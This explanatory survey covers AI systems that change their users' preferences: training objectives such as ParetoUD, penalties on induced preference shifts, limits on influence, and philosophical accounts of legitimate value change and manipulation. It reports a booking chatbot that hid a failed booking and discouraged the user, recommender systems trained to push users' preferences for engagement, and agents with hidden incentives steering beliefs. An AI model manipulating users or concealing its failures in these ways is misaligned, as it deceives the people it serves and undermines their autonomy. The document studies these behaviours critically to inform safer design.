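Here θ\* is the privileged cognitive state, which the person may never have been in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for example, refers to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. Since nobody is in such a state, nobody can give feedback from it. Other researchers try to infer what a person would want without her biases, for instance when she eats a doughnut after saying she wouldn't.

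Even with the right θ\*, a system may move the person away from it, as Derek's assistant does if his designers privilege his ambition.

The choice of θ\* is the harder problem. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's:

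| Who evaluates the step | Influence (conspiracy theories or a nudge) | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, or tired Diana | −100 | 10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist, or energised Diana | 100 | −100 |

Many people would side with natural Bob but energised Diana, although nudging her might be paternalistic. An objective that uses only the rewards and the probabilities of change can't match both judgements. A system that optimises real-time reward influences both Bob and Diana, while one that optimises natural-shifts reward leaves both alone.

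Designers could settle these two cases by hand, but a social media feed may affect its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, and its designers can't choose the right version of the person for every possible change. Adding information to the model, such as how each change came about, might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but somebody would have to decide which information matters.

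### Help that every version accepts

The other objective that Carroll and colleagues propose, ParetoUD, gives every version of the person a veto. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

Every version of the person that the system could bring about must consider the policy at least as good as inaction. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, which means that no other policy that meets the first condition is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

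Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can encourage either career or do nothing, which leaves Taylor stuck. Suppose the scores over a single step are:

| Who evaluates the step | Encouraging cooking | Encouraging teaching | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor while stuck | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 3 | 10 | 0 |

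The versions disagree about which career is best, but all of them prefer either one to being stuck, so both kinds of encouragement pass. Doing nothing also passes, but it is not Pareto efficient because every version prefers both alternatives. ParetoUD therefore requires the system to encourage one of the careers, but does not determine which.

In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes. Over three steps, natural Bob scores inaction at 30 points and a policy of showing him a single conspiracy theory at −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. Bob the conspiracy theorist would prefer that policy, scoring it at −100 and inaction at −300, but natural Bob's veto rules it out.

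Unlike real-time reward, ParetoUD doesn't require comparing one version's scores with another's. Multiplying all of Taylor the cook's scores by 1,000 wouldn't change which policies pass.

The test can still give odd results. Suppose Taylor as a cook would score teaching at −1, and Taylor as a teacher would score cooking at −1. Each career then fails the test, because one version of Taylor would rather be stuck. But the test uses expected totals, so a system that tossed a coin to choose the career would pass, because the cook and the teacher would each give it an expected score of (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5.

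Versions of the person that never come about can also veto an option. Suppose the system could talk Taylor into despising work, and that this version of Taylor would score both careers at −1 and being stuck at 0. That version would veto both careers and the coin toss, even if the system never used this ability. A more persuasive system may therefore have fewer acceptable ways to help.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, because inaction always passes the test. This criticism is fair when people's possible selves disagree as sharply as Bob's, but in a case like Taylor's, ParetoUD rejects inaction. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is very cautious. They suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system.

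### The eight objectives compared

The table shows what the best policy under each objective does in three of the examples. Bob starts in his natural state, Derek starts out ambitious, and the reader starts out trusting. The interactions last at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
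| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait, then news once she is disillusioned |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would probably have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
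| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable version, compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid objectionable influence in all three cases, and both do so by choosing inaction (in the reader's case, showing news counts as inaction). Both would also choose inaction for Diana, leaving her on her couch.

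The objectives also differ in what somebody has to know before training:

| Objective | What somebody has to know | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time or final reward | Nothing about how people change, because training finds out which changes bring reward | Users or raters, through feedback |
| Initial or myopic reward | How people evaluate things at the start, or now | Users or raters |
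| Natural-shifts reward | How people would change without the system, and how they would then evaluate each step | Researchers who study non-users |
| Constrained real-time reward | How people would change without the system and under each policy | Researchers who study users and non-users |
| Privileged reward | Which version of the person is right, and how that version evaluates each step | Designers, by an ethical judgement |
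| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about, and how each would evaluate each policy | People already in those states |

Carroll and colleagues suggest that researchers could gather this knowledge by fitting one reward function to the feedback of everyone in a given cognitive state, and learning from records how people move between states. To find out how Taylor would feel as a cook, for example, they could ask cooks who were once just as undecided.

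This again assumes that people in the same cognitive state respond to the system in the same way, which is doubtful in Taylor's case. People who became cooks on their own may be happier in the job than people who needed an AI system to push them into it.

### Removing the reward for influence

Designers can also keep an objective such as clicks but stop counting the part of the reward that comes from changing people. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed path-specific objectives, which do this using a causal diagram like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans drew for recommender systems. Designers mark the user's opinions in the diagram as something the system must not use as a means. Training then counts only the reward that arrives by other paths, such as the direct path from a recommendation to a click.

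Under this proposal, a day of jazz from the music assistant counts only for what it would be worth to the listener if the assistant had not changed her taste. Carroll and colleagues group the proposal with natural-shifts reward because one version of the proposal also evaluates actions by the preferences people would naturally have had.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change people, but it doesn't prevent the change. If hearing nothing but classical music made the listener sick of it, the assistant would keep playing it, because its objective would still be calculated as if she liked it. The approach relies on accidental effects being less harmful than effects that training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues formalised this assumption as a condition they called stability. According to Carroll and colleagues, many real settings do not appear to meet this condition, including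 the recommender system that Farquhar and colleagues simulated.

The designers have to supply the diagram and decide which parts of it are off limits. They also need an estimate of what the user's preferences would have been without the system's influence.

### Penalising unusual shifts

Recommender systems keep long records of what people saw and chose, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, show how developers could use such records to predict a new system's effects before releasing it. The method has four steps:

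1. The developers train a neural network on past sessions. From the items a user has seen and chosen so far, it estimates the user's preferences at the next step.
2. They can't observe preferences, so they check the estimates by the choices these predict. For this they need a choice model, which is an assumption about how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item.
3. They simulate the new recommender system. The network estimates a user's preferences, the choice model picks an item, and the network takes this choice into account for its next estimate.
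4. They compare the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", which are changes they consider unlikely to cause problems.

The study uses two kinds of safe shift. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is whatever change would occur if a system recommended items at random, which stands in for the user's natural development. The researchers would have preferred to use how people develop when they can see and take in all the available content, but nobody can collect such data. Random recommendations aren't neutral, since they also polarised users somewhat in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

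The distance between the preferences a system brings about and a safe shift is

D = sum over t of the expected value of (x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe)

Here x_t is the item the user chooses, u_t is the user's preferences under the system, and u_t^safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe shift. The dot product x · u measures how well an item suits the preferences. Suppose items and preferences are arrows of length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A user's preferences start at 130°, and the system moves them to 80°, where she chooses an article at 80°. The article suits her new preferences perfectly (1) and her old ones less well (0.64), so this step adds 0.36 to the distance. If the system moved her preferences to 270° and she chose an article there, the step would add 1.77, because she would have disliked that article before the shift.

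To penalise such departures, Carroll and colleagues trained a recommender system on the sum of three equally weighted scores for how well the chosen items suit the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under random recommendations.

The study used simulated users, whose preferences followed an economic theory in which people gradually adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The study also made users' choices more predictable around certain preferences, which gave a recommender system an incentive to push users towards those preferences.

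In the first experiments, the systems trained directly on these simulated users, and the researchers knew exactly how preferences changed. The table gives average totals per session:

| How well the items suited | Short-sighted system, no penalty | Long-term system, no penalty | Long-term system, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
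| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system got the most engagement and pushed users' preferences towards a single spot. Adding the penalty made the items suit users' initial preferences far better, but reduced engagement by about 30%, although the researchers describe the loss as slight. This left the system with less engagement than the short-sighted one, and a company might be reluctant to accept that loss.

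The penalised system's items also suited users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which suggests a mild form of reward lock-in. The researchers warn against penalising every departure from initial preferences, which is partly why they added random recommendations as a second standard. Training directly rewarded the measures in the table's two lower rows, so the improvement there shows that the optimisation worked but is not independent evidence that users were better off.

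Real developers would have to learn from their records how preferences change. When the researchers did this, using 7,500 simulated sessions of ten steps each, the penalised system did almost as well as before, with 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 for initial preferences. But the learned model overestimated the system without a penalty, predicting a total of 7.17 over the three rows when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised system higher, which is enough for a developer choosing between the two. For a developer deciding whether a single system was safe enough to release, an error of this size could be serious.

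The method uses the records to estimate how preferences change, but the developers have to specify the choice model, the safe shifts and the weight of the penalty. The method still worked fairly well when the choice model was somewhat wrong, but this result comes only from simulated users. The researchers expect that real people, whose preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, would require much more data and more varied data.

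### Limits on how a system may change someone

A penalty allows more influence if the gain in engagement is large enough. Kanwal and Tran instead propose fixed limits on how a system may change people while it tries to improve their well-being. They treat this as a control problem, in which a controller steers something that changes over time. At each step t, their model contains:

- x_t: the state of the world.
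- θ_t: the person's preferences.
- b_t: the person's beliefs about the world.
- a_t: the system's action.
- m_t: the design of the interaction, such as how the system presents options.

The next world state, preferences and beliefs all depend on these five:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P( · | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

Unlike a DR-MDP, this model represents preferences and beliefs separately. It also divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. Alice's craving for a burger and her commitment to her health belong to different layers. The system chooses a_t, while designers and institutions choose m_t, so the model can separate the effects of an algorithm from those of the app around it.

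The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, but only among policies that respect five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call the constraints meta-preferences, although designers would set them and the person might not share them.

| Constraint | What it limits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between layers of preference | Sum of γ^t × conflict at step t ≤ ε_coh |
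| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction when the person looks back at the end | Dissatisfaction according to θ_T ≤ ε_refl |
| Bounded influence | Distance from the preferences under a baseline policy | Sum of Δ_t ≤ B, and every Δ_t ≤ δ_max |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences | Expected error at the next step ≤ error now |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what the person wants | None given |

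Here γ is a discount factor, T is the last step, and ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max are tolerances that designers choose. Δ_t is the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline.

A coherence constraint would allow Alice's assistant to end the conflict between her craving and her commitment by getting her to give up the commitment. Reflective endorsement, like final reward, relies on the person's final preferences, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would be satisfied when he looked back. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob if the theories were false. But the music listener can come to prefer jazz without believing anything false, so the main protection left to her is bounded influence.

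Suppose her preference for jazz is 0 under the baseline, and the assistant raises it to 1 after five days and keeps it there for the other 25. The daily distances from the baseline add up to 25, so the total limit allows the change if B is 25 and forbids it if B is 24. The longer a change lasts, the more of B it uses up. δ_max is described as a limit on how fast preferences may change, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump of that size.

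The formula can also miss polarisation, because it compares expected preferences. Suppose a moderate reader's political position is 0, and a system is equally likely to push it to −1 or +1. The expected position is still 0, so Δ_t is 0.

Bounded influence also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that designers might compare an educational system's effects with those of a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They add that a no-intervention baseline suits cases of manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where someone may need help to change. They present the model as a starting point and have not tested it on people. Researchers would still have to work out how to infer layers of preference from behaviour and predict how these layers change, and designers would have to choose the baseline and all the tolerances.

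### When a system holds on to old values

Several of these proposals keep a system close to what a person wanted at some earlier time or would have wanted without the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) studies what might happen if a whole population used personal assistants that held on to people's past values while social conditions changed. Its results come from equations and computer simulations, not data from real users.

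Each person in the model has values V, and their assistant has a record M of those values. E stands for the values that would work best under present conditions. Leaving out social influence and random variation, the values change at each step as follows:

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

The person learns from experience at rate w, which moves V towards E. The assistant pulls V back towards its record with strength α, and updates the record at rate λ. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but acknowledges that this is an unusual use of the term. α measures how strongly the assistant draws people towards the values they used to hold.

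If conditions change at a steady rate, people end up a fixed number of steps behind:

lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With w at 0.05, the standard setting in the simulations, the formula gives:

| Strength of the pull (α) | Lag if the assistant updates slowly (λ = 0.1) | Lag if it updates quickly (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 24 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 40 steps |

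People might not notice the delay, because the assistant's record is only 1/λ steps behind their own values (10 steps when λ is 0.1), however strong the pull. In the model, people use an assistant less if it doesn't seem to match their values, but at the standard settings a gap of 10 steps reduces use by only about 0.2%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the person and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind.

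They also simulated sudden changes in conditions. After an extreme change, people with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) had not recovered when the simulation ended about 120 steps later. The basic equations imply that they would eventually recover if conditions then stayed the same. Recovery takes longer if society's conditions depend on what people value, because people who are slow to change also slow down the changes around them.

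The paper proves that under steady change, a stronger pull always makes people worse off in the model. But the model's assumptions largely guarantee this result. The assistant can only pull people towards their past values, so it can't help them by giving them new information or manipulate them into wanting something new. The model also treats adaptation to present conditions as beneficial. If a society became more hostile to a minority, people who kept their old values would count as badly adapted. The paper states that it makes no ethical claim here, and that resisting social change can be a moral duty.

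As a remedy, they propose that the pull should weaken whenever people fall behind:

change in α = −η × α × (distance between V and E)² + κ × (α_target − α)

Here η sets how quickly the pull weakens, and κ sets how quickly it returns to its normal level, α_target. In the simulations, adjusting the pull this way released people from their old values after a shock. It worked better if the assistant also updated its record faster, because otherwise the old record pulled people back once α had recovered. The authors warn that rapid adjustments could make a real system swing back and forth.

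A real assistant would also need to know E to apply this rule. The researchers set E in the simulations, but in real use someone would have to judge which values suit present conditions, much as the designers of a privileged reward function have to judge which version of a person is right.

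## Which changes in preferences are acceptable?

Suppose the thought of eating strawberries makes a woman feel sick, and she says, correctly, that she would not enjoy them. Her AI assistant knows that if she tried them a few times, they would become her favourite food. It persuades her to try them, and she comes to love them. Armstrong used this example in his debate with Shah and thought the change seemed fine. But an assistant that forced heroin on her would also leave her wanting something she used to refuse.

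Armstrong wanted a rule that would forbid the heroin and allow some gentle arguing for the strawberries, without protecting people's tastes so strictly that they could never learn anything new. For a very capable machine, arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing, since either would work. People would therefore have to build in their own judgement of what separates the two, including what counts as genuine consent.

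Rewards alone don't determine which changes in preferences are acceptable. Bob and Diana have identical rewards, yet many people would protect him from conspiracy theories and encourage her to become more active.

Designers could try to add whatever makes the two cases different, but Carroll and colleagues think it would be very hard in practice to get every relevant fact from people and express it as a reward. Philosophers and AI researchers also disagree about which facts are relevant.

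### Preferences about a whole life

One answer is that the preferences that matter don't change, because they concern whole lives. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, Russell gives this answer in *Human Compatible*. If Alice could watch a film of each life she might lead, complete with every meal, illness and change in her tastes, she could rank the lives by which she would rather have. Her ranking could stay the same while her tastes changed. It could also cover the changes themselves, if she preferred a life in which she learned to like vegetables to one in which an app taught her to stop caring.

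Such a ranking can capture things that a sum of daily rewards misses. For example, two lives may contain the same good and bad years in opposite orders, and many people would choose the life that gets better. Some philosophers hold that how people see the story of their life adds to their well-being in its own right.

The newcomer who wrote the summary objects that nobody can grasp options this large. Even if Alice could, she would have to watch the films at some point in her life. Derek Parfit argued in 1982 that because people live in time, every evaluation of a life comes from a particular moment in it. Alice might choose one film while worried about her health and another after her assistant had soothed her. Somebody would then have to decide which of her rankings counts, and the proposal was meant to avoid that choice.

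### Weighing earlier and later selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew accepts that a person's past, present and future selves may disagree, and gives each of them a weight. The value of an option is then a weighted average:

value = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + w_n × u_n

Here u₁ to u_n are the scores that the different selves give the option, and the weights w₁ to w_n add up to 1.

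In a single step of Bob's case, natural Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and doing nothing at 10, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores them at 100 and −100. If both sets of preferences get equal weight, showing him conspiracy theories scores 0 and doing nothing scores −45. Doing nothing scores higher only if natural Bob's preferences get more than about 65% of the weight.

The same figures apply to Diana. Designers could protect Bob and still nudge Diana by giving natural Bob 70% of the weight and tired Diana 50%. But they would first have to decide that energised Diana deserves more weight than Bob the conspiracy theorist, and the formula provides no basis for that decision. The formula also requires the scores of different selves to be on the same scale.

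Pettigrew's theory is about people who decide for themselves. Carroll and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but raise two difficulties. First, a person who sets new weights at every decision may end up with an inconsistent plan. For example, a student who always gives most of the weight to her present self might start a long medical training because she wants to be a doctor, then quit halfway because she would now rather travel. Finishing or never starting might have been better by either set of preferences. Second, the scores may already include the weights. If natural Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 even for a time when he would enjoy them, he has already taken that enjoyment into account.

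*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, adds that this approach overlooks what makes someone a single person. A woman who saves for her retirement usually thinks of herself as planning one life, not as settling a dispute between a younger and an older stranger.

### Changes that nobody can judge in advance

A weighted average needs a score from each future self. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't always provide that score. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having one will be like for her, and becoming a parent may also change what she cares about. If she can't tell how her later self would value parenthood, she has no rational basis for the choice, whatever weight she gives that self. In a 2022 review, Paul was not persuaded by Pettigrew's theory.

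An AI system could learn from thousands of parents how satisfied they are and predict how satisfied she would be, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because those parents judge their lives by values that parenthood may have given them. Even a reliable prediction that she will approve of her new life doesn't give her, as she is now, a reason to want to become a person who approves of it.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, replies to this kind of doubt in *Aspiration* (2018). People often work towards a value that they only partly understand, as when someone takes a music class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. Her reasons improve as she goes along, and she can stop if nothing comes of it. This suggests a practical difference between strawberries and heroin, because a first strawberry teaches someone about strawberries and leaves her free to refuse a second,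 while heroin can take away her ability to go back. But parenthood can't be reversed either, and few people would conclude that encouraging it is always wrong.

### Can later approval justify an influence?

If people can't judge some changes beforehand, we could ask them afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" after the nudge. By that standard, the energised Diana would justify her trainer, but Bob the conspiracy theorist would also justify his feed, because he is glad that it showed him what he now takes to be the truth.

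Carroll and colleagues report Pettigrew's (2022) objection that an illegitimate nudge may itself cause people to approve of it. Pettigrew proposes that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. ParetoUD extends this idea from single nudges to whole policies.

This stricter test can still allow the strawberries, which the woman dislikes at first, because Pettigrew requires only her overall judgement to be favourable. That judgement gives some weight to what she values at other times as well as to what she values now. Suppose she scores eating strawberries at −2 now and would score it at 8 later, with 0 for avoiding them. If she weights the two scores equally, eating them is worth 3 to her overall, so she can approve of the change before it happens. If she scores a heroin habit at −100 now and would score it at 20 later, it is worth −40 overall, and she rejects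 it.

Even if a person approves of a change both before and after it happens, that is not enough if something was wrong with the earlier preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examines adaptive preferences, which people form unintentionally as they adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman who has never had the chance to study may say that she doesn't want to, and may be content with an assistant that never mentions it. She would approve of the assistant both before and after using it, because the lack of opportunity had already shaped her preferences.

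Adaptation isn't always a reason for suspicion. If a runner injures her knee and comes to love swimming, nobody would tell her that her new preference doesn't count. Offering people the missing option again can help distinguish suspect adaptations from acceptable ones. If a music assistant had hidden the classical recordings, and the listener went back to them as soon as she could, her satisfaction with jazz would have been poor evidence of what she wanted. If she stayed with jazz, the evidence would be better, but she might also have stayed because she had lost her taste for classical music.

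Kanwal and Tran's criterion of reflective endorsement also relies on later approval. It rules out changes that people come to regret, such as a habit of endless scrolling. They note that designers could require approval over a longer period instead of at a single moment, which would also rule out changes that people regret only intermittently. Even then, the criterion would not rule out a lasting change that removed the person's reasons for regret.

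Later approval can therefore help justify an influence, but it isn't enough on its own. It counts for more if the person knows how the system influenced her, has spent some time away from the system and can still choose what she gave up. Even then, Alice might approve of having stopped caring about her health. Whether her approval is enough to justify the change depends on what she had agreed to beforehand, or on how her assistant changed her mind.

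### Asking people how they may be changed

People often have meta-preferences, which are views about which preferences they would like to have and how others may change them. The woman in Armstrong's example might want to enjoy more kinds of fruit, and she might be happy for her assistant to argue with her as long as it doesn't trick her.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that companies could ask people which changes they find acceptable. Meta, for instance, could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender systems take the answers into account. It could also ask them later whether they approve of any change that has occurred. A person might also ask a recommender system to influence her, for example to get her to learn more mathematics.

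A DR-MDP can represent such wishes only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another as well as what the system does. But this may not protect people if the objective adds up the scores. In the earlier example, turning a classical listener into a jazz listener earned 250 points over 30 days, and respecting her taste earned 180. If she scored the change at −50, changing her would still earn 200. Over 60 days, changing her would earn 550 points before the deduction and respecting her taste would earn 360, so she would have to score the change below −190 to prevent it.

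Designers could instead treat her objection as a veto, but they would then need a rule for when she may withdraw it. Alice's first instruction, to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, was such a veto, and she later withdrew it. If the assistant accepts every withdrawal at once, it may gain by persuading her to make one, but if it accepts none, she can never undo the veto. Casinos that let gamblers ban themselves face a similar problem, and some require a waiting period before a gambler can return. A delay gives a passing craving time to fade, but it doesn't help against an assistant that can keep trying to persuade her throughout the wait.

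Carroll and colleagues add that some companies' interests conflict directly with their users' meta-preferences. Meta, for example, loses revenue if it helps a user who wants to spend less time on Facebook. They also think it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences, such as a user's wish for a chatbot to help him hate his neighbours.

### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, judges a change in values by how it happens instead of by its result. In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of blog posts, Ammann mainly argues that AI systems must not cause illegitimate changes in people's values and must not prevent legitimate ones. A ban on influence would satisfy only the first requirement. A therapy chatbot that kept Charlie from ever doubting his habit of avoiding people would fail the second, even if it never changed his mind about anything. Ammann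 made the same argument in a 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz:

- **Daniel** finds a jazz concert boring but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively until he appreciates the music.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that reveres jazz. The cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too.
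- **Finley** has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows them video after video about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed.

All three end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with Elsa's case. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more people determine it themselves and the more freely they can slow it, stop it or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case falls in between. Finley was free to close the app, though such apps can encourage compulsive use. But Finley hadn't been looking for a new interest, and the company designed its recommendations largely to make money.

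If we add some facts that the model leaves out, this account explains why many people would judge Bob's and Diana's cases differently. Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, and she can switch it off. Bob didn't ask for conspiracy theories, and he may no longer trust anybody who could talk him out of them. If Bob had gone looking for the theories and somebody else had installed Diana's trainer without asking her, the judgement would be less clear.

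One reader objected that some good changes can't let people stop halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. Ammann saw merit in this objection, since people can be better off for having committed themselves. A rule based on legitimacy would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that each person could control. Ammann accepts such losses because giving up on legitimacy might lead to much worse ones.

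A fair process can also have a terrible result, since someone might reason freely towards a cruel view of other people. Ammann doesn't claim that legitimacy makes a change morally good, so an assistant that respected legitimate changes would need other reasons for refusing to help that person act on the view. Ammann also regards the account as a starting point that still has to be tested on harder cases, such as parenting and education.

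### When does influence become manipulation?

Manipulation is the clearest example of an unacceptable process, but researchers don't agree on a definition. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements that a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot illustrates these elements. When its booking tool failed, the chatbot discouraged a user who wanted a film festival pass, rather than reporting the failure.

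| Element | What it means | The booking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people brought the system more reward in training | Yes, because mentioning the error led to poor ratings |
| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning for the effect, not by chance | Probably, because it used the tactic systematically |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | Yes, because the user couldn't see the error |
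| Harm | People would have been better off otherwise | Depends on what "otherwise" means |

A system with an incentive to manipulate people may not do so, because training may never lead it to act on that incentive. Manipulation can also happen without an incentive, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by luck. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of manipulation in practice, so changing those incentives could prevent it.

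Having "intent" in this sense does not imply that the chatbot has a mind. One way to test for intent is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, researchers could retrain the booking chatbot with users who disliked being discouraged, and see whether it stopped discouraging them. There is no agreed measure of intent, but a definition of manipulation that left it out would include accidents.

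Manipulation differs from persuasion in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they know about it but don't agree. It is harder to say how much people have to know. The festival user knew that she was talking to a chatbot, but not that the booking had failed or that training had rewarded the chatbot for changing the subject. Asking people whether they noticed an influence can itself lead them to say yes.

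*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective they don't know about. It cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. By contrast, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. Suppose that whenever a user tries to leave a companion app, it says it will be heartbroken. She may recognise the trick, resent it and stay anyway. The app hasn't hidden its tactic or coerced her in the usual sense of leaving her only one acceptable option, but many people would still call this manipulation.

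Whether an influence is harmful depends on what it is compared with. Compared with saying nothing, the chatbot's advice did no obvious harm, because the user would still have had no festival pass. But she could have bought the pass elsewhere if the chatbot had reported the error. Some influence that bypasses people's reasoning may also benefit others. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change it. Measuring this effect more precisely won't settle whether the default wrongs people, because that is a moral question.

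A system could change people's preferences in objectionable ways without saying anything false, because true statements can also be used to manipulate. In Carroll and colleagues' example, someone keeps a friend off a plane by telling her about recent crashes, all of which happened. Kanwal and Tran's criterion of epistemic integrity, which forbids a system to worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences, would rule this out only if the selection of facts gave the friend a mistaken idea of the risk. They deliberately exclude moral disagreements from the criterion.

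### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an AI assistant. They argue that some changes in preferences are easy to accommodate because people are only learning what they wanted all along or correcting a mistake about the world. In those cases, an assistant can aim at what people would want if they were better informed. But when someone's values really change, the new values may be no better informed than the old ones, so more information doesn't favour either.

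*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. For a general assistant, these norms come from an ideal of good assistance. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what people want. It helps them make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best, and it gives their deeper values some priority over passing requests. It lets those values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people's values, and may refuse to help someone harm them.

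If Alice asked for fast food, such an assistant might remind her of her earlier request and ask whether she had changed her mind. It would not cancel the order without telling her, or soothe her until she stopped worrying. It would still take her answer into account, but it would not try to maximise her satisfaction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this. Contractors who rate answers for helpfulness or truthfulness are judging whether an answer meets a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. Developers could therefore train an assistant on people's judgements of good assistance, while it separately learns what each user wants.

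An assistant that follows a role can still have an incentive to change people. Suppose its reward depends on the task a user sets, and it can earn 10 points for booking a hotel but only 2 for planning a complicated trip. If it maximises its total over many tasks, it gains by persuading the user to ask for hotels. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that rank outcomes only when the sequence of tasks is the same, and have no preference between different sequences. Such an assistant would do each task as well as it could, but would have no reason to influence which task came next. They say it remains unclear how to build such a system at scale.

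The ideal of a good assistant also needs an account such as Ammann's, because it allows people's values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways without explaining which ways those are. People expect different things of different helpers. If a customer orders dessert, a waiter should bring it, but a coach she hired to keep her off sugar should at least object.

### Teaching and therapy

Some researchers have proposed the more cautious approach of treating all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that this would condemn systems whose purpose is to influence people. A program that chooses mathematics exercises for a pupil has an incentive to change what she believes and can do, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. A therapist who never changed any client's outlook would also be useless.

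Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that many institutions shape preferences deliberately, and should. Aristotle thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. Schools in democracies try to teach tolerance and fairness, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Kanwal and Tran also mention their earlier finding that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken ideas of how learning works, and change when someone corrects those ideas.

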